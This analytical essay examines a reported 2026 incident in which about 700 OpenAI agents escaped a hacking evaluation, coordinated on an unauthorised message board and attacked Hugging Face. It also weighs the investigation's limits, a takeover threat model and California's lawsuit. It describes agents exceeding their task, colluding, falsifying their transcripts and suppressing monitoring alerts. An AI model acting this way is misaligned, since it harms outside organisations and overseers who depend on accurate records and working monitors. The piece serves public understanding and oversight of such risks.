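About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. To check how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The counts could change if Hugging Face's records showed more agents, or if someone proved that agents had altered the board. But only an enormous error would overturn the finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

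The evidence of cooperation is just as good. Agents gave one another assignments, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the board while it was active. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own task so that others could learn from the result. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they did it so readily. If it turned out that someone had told these agents to work as a team, the cooperation would still be real, but it would have been authorised.

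The agents' aim is harder to establish. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal solutions. This conclusion relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal all their motives. But it also fits what they did, since they had little reason to steal answers they already had. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the transcript check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

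A good test of the motive would be to rerun the evaluation in a sealed simulation and tell the agents exactly how the scorer works. The result would nearly settle the question if they no longer attacked, but the motive would again be a guess if they still did. The investigators couldn't run this test with the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that even its own researchers had no access.

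### What they could not rule out

Several other possibilities remained open at the end of the investigation.

| Possibility | Why it remained open | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents falsified their records more widely | Skilful tampering would be hard to see | Logs stored where no agent could reach them |
| Agents erased records after 13 July | The agreed dates ended on 13 July | OpenAI's records from the following week |
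| Agents running on other models took part | The data had small gaps | A full list of the agents on the network |
| The AI that analysed the transcripts misled the investigators | It was one of the models in the attack | People, or another company's model, repeating a random part of the work |

"Cannot rule out" does not indicate how likely something is, and these possibilities differ a good deal in likelihood. The investigators found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials. If agents had gone on to erase the evidence of large deceptions, the investigators would have expected to find some intermediate cases, but they found none. Because the search did detect the simple cases, the lack of intermediate ones is reasonable evidence that agents did not go on to do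 this. It isn't conclusive, since the automated search also missed some tampering that the investigators later found by other means.

The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week. There is little doubt that agents misbehaved outside those dates. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they broke into more of its own systems after 13 July. It has little reason to invent this. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is complete, and in particular whether the agents used their new access to hide what they had done. The records from that week could strengthen or weaken the claim, provided the agents had not already altered them.

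The doubt about the analysis is more awkward. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were Sol. Its accounts contained mistakes and often favored the agent it was reading about. One described a deceptive act against Hugging Face without making clear that the act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they were "not confident" that they would have noticed.

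### The terms of access

Critics thought the investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI had limited it too much. OpenAI set the dates, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that official investigators get after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

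Some of this is unfair to OpenAI. The original agreement was for two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they said their data was incomplete. It also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators say that, apart from what the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They refused payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

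The critics are right about the incentives, and the investigators partly agree. The investigators wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

These limits give little reason to doubt the report's count of 700 OpenAI agents that attacked another company, because OpenAI had no motive to help outsiders discover that. They are a good reason, though, not to be reassured by what the report leaves out. For example, it contains no finding that OpenAI's safeguards were poor, but the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

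### "More than 50% of the way"

Soon after the investigation, Cotra wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. In a reward hack, a model gets a high score without doing its task. A typical case early in 2026 was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and researched ways to falsify their records.

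She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then disable the systems that might detect them and recruit newer models as the company built them. If the company kept handing its work to AI, the agents might end up controlling the company, and governments that depended on its models would be exposed too. Her six-month forecast was only about the first step, though some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time.

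The 50% figure isn't a measurement, because nobody can measure how far a cheating agent is from a takeover, and the second half may be far harder than the first. The agents in July were also trying to fool an automated scorer. In every case the investigators saw, that was the reason an agent gave for wanting to alter its transcript. Hiding for months from people who are looking for you is a different problem. Cotra replies that the same techniques changed the records that people read, and that the agents might have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool investigators.

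Only a takeover could demonstrate the full claim, but parts of it can be tested. In a realistic simulation of a company, researchers could give agents the chance to keep an unauthorised copy running for weeks while staff search for it. If the agents succeeded, the first step would be a demonstrated hazard rather than an inference. If capable agents repeatedly failed, or had the chance and didn't take it, her argument would be much weaker. Some relevant evidence has appeared since. According to Boone, California's lawsuit cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Her argument depends on agents having this ability, among others, but the report doesn't show that they wanted a lasting foothold.

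### Poor security or a dangerous model

Other people saw the incident as a failure of security. They asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on computers with no internet connection, which would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI also set up the test in a way that encouraged bad behaviour. It told agents to hack, gave many of them tasks they couldn't complete, and ran them without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

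These facts explain how the attack was possible, but not why the agents carried it out. Their instructions limited them to one weakness in one program, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and wrong. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away, so the situation did not force the others to join.

The two readings are compatible, because the attack needed both a weak barrier and agents that would go through it. But they suggest different remedies. Better isolation would protect the public from tests, but customers deliberately give agents access to the internet and company accounts, often without such a barrier. For those uses, it matters whether the models would behave like this when nobody has asked them to hack anything. Researchers could test this by giving the same models ordinary tasks, some of them impossible, and checking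 whether they attack other systems. If they never did, the security explanation would be much more plausible.

### California's complaint

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a state law that allows the state to stop a public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. To win, the state has to show that they are more likely true than not.

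| Allegation | What the state has to prove |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents did harm | For a nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, which OpenAI helped to cause |
| OpenAI lacked proper safeguards | That its way of testing broke another law or was unfair, or that it made the interference unreasonable |
| The attack was foreseeable | Not a separate offence, but evidence that OpenAI knowingly created the nuisance |
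| OpenAI misled the public | That its statements were likely to deceive people, even if it didn't intend to and nobody relied on them |

Some of the harm is easy to prove. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. But a public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company is normally a matter for that company. The state therefore argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". It needs evidence about the other incidents to support either the prediction about future risk or the suspicion that there were more attacks.

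The California Attorney General objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections when training and experimenting with models. OpenAI did turn off its cyberattack filters for ExploitGym, but evaluators often have to turn off safeguards, as Anthropic did in its weapons tests of Opus 4. The state has a stronger case on containment and monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarizes the complaint, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI has admitted that it first heard of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, which makes the allegation easy to believe.

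The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before. OpenAI told METR that on 26 June, 11 days before the evaluation began, a model gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems for the first time. If managers ignored this sign, knowing about it in June and going ahead anyway, that is strong evidence that they knowingly created a danger, whereas if they missed it and found out only afterwards, it is evidence of poor monitoring. The state also has to be careful about hindsight when it calls the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for years, so it was predictable that some agents would get out, but the scale was less predictable. Even in late July, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and was astonished to learn that hundreds had worked together.

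The claim about misleading the public may be the easiest to prove, because it concerns OpenAI's statements rather than its models. According to the state, OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If those statements were untrue, the state could win this part of the case even if no agent had ever harmed anyone. OpenAI's defence will depend on the exact wording, because a promise to work towards strong monitoring is harder to prove false than a claim to have it already.

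Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted documents. The state argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. Obstruction would not prove that there were more violations, but California courts may count deliberate suppression of evidence against a party, for the same reason that a reader may suspect a developer that leaves out an easy and relevant test.

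### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, warned the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

There is some truth in the first part of the reply, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a British government test in the same month. But problems at other laboratories wouldn't excuse OpenAI's conduct or change whether its statements about its own monitoring were accurate. The reply could also hurt the company in court, because if every major laboratory has identified the danger, OpenAI could have foreseen it. It might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, if they were as good as everyone else's. The repairs matter mainly to what happens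 next, since a judge has less reason to order changes that the company has already made.

Neither side argues that the agents acted on their own. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, but the AFP story in The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), describes the suit as being about agents that "went rogue". A nonprofit law group had already attacked that defence in September, when it sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's view that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a state law in force since January bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit completely without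 merit.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### "Over 80 times"

The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This is the most widely repeated number in the lawsuit. His press release gives the number as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

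That last version is the most likely to mislead, because it suggests 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's report of the suit didn't explain what the 80 incidents were either. They could include anything from an agent leaving a note where it shouldn't to an agent breaking into another company. Bonta's wording implies that the whole Hugging Face attack, with its 700 agents, counts as a single incident. Counting by agent would give a much larger number, and counting only cases where an outsider suffered damage would probably give a smaller one.

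OpenAI has described only some incidents publicly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure scheme in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers another batch in October, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened. The two batches contain ten incidents. Stanciuc lists other cases from the complaint, including one involving the Wikimedia Foundation and one in which agents took data from Australian government websites. Without a full list, nobody outside OpenAI can say how these incidents overlap with the 80.

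The number is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not unique, because OpenAI reported it despite the embarrassment, but it is poor evidence of how often agents escape. Nobody has said how many tests OpenAI ran, and a single evaluation in July involved tens of thousands of agents. The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked, since a company that searched its old logs thoroughly could report more incidents than one that didn't, even if its agents had caused fewer. A useful list would give each incident's date, the model involved, the systems it reached, any damage, and who noticed it first.

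The definition also matters in court, because the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a judge counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions the state attributes to the agents in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be $44 million per defendant. Counting every customer who saw a misleading statement could make it far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the smaller of these fines.

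### What one incident changes

The attack showed that OpenAI's agents, running a hacking test without their usual filters, could escape, cooperate and break into another company. That hazard no longer needs to be proved, but the attack is evidence about other settings only to the extent that they resemble that test.

Suppose one team has built two test environments. Outsiders think there is a 4% chance that the team's methods have a serious weakness. With the weakness, agents have a 50% chance of escaping from an environment in a given year, and without it they have a 1% chance. At a standard of proof of 95%, both environments count as shown safe enough. Then agents escape from the first one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the methods are weak is now

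0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01)

or about 68%. If the team changes nothing, the chance of an escape from the second environment in the following year rises from about 3% to about 34%, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. It no longer counts as shown safe, and at 68% it doesn't count as shown dangerous. If a different team had built the second environment by unrelated methods, the escape from the first would have told outsiders almost nothing about it.

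Developers who relied on the same assumptions as OpenAI are in the position of the second environment. If their safety cases assumed that agents running separately can't coordinate, or that staff would notice an attack within hours, they need new evidence for those assumptions after July. The incident is less relevant to someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails, because most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. But Sol was already on the market, so experimental models aren't the only ones willing to join such an attack.

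OpenAI's reply to California is also relevant. If every major laboratory has the same problem, the incident is evidence about all of them and weakens their earlier assurances too. Other developers can respond by having skilled testers and capable agents try to break out of their test environments, and by publishing how often those attempts succeed.
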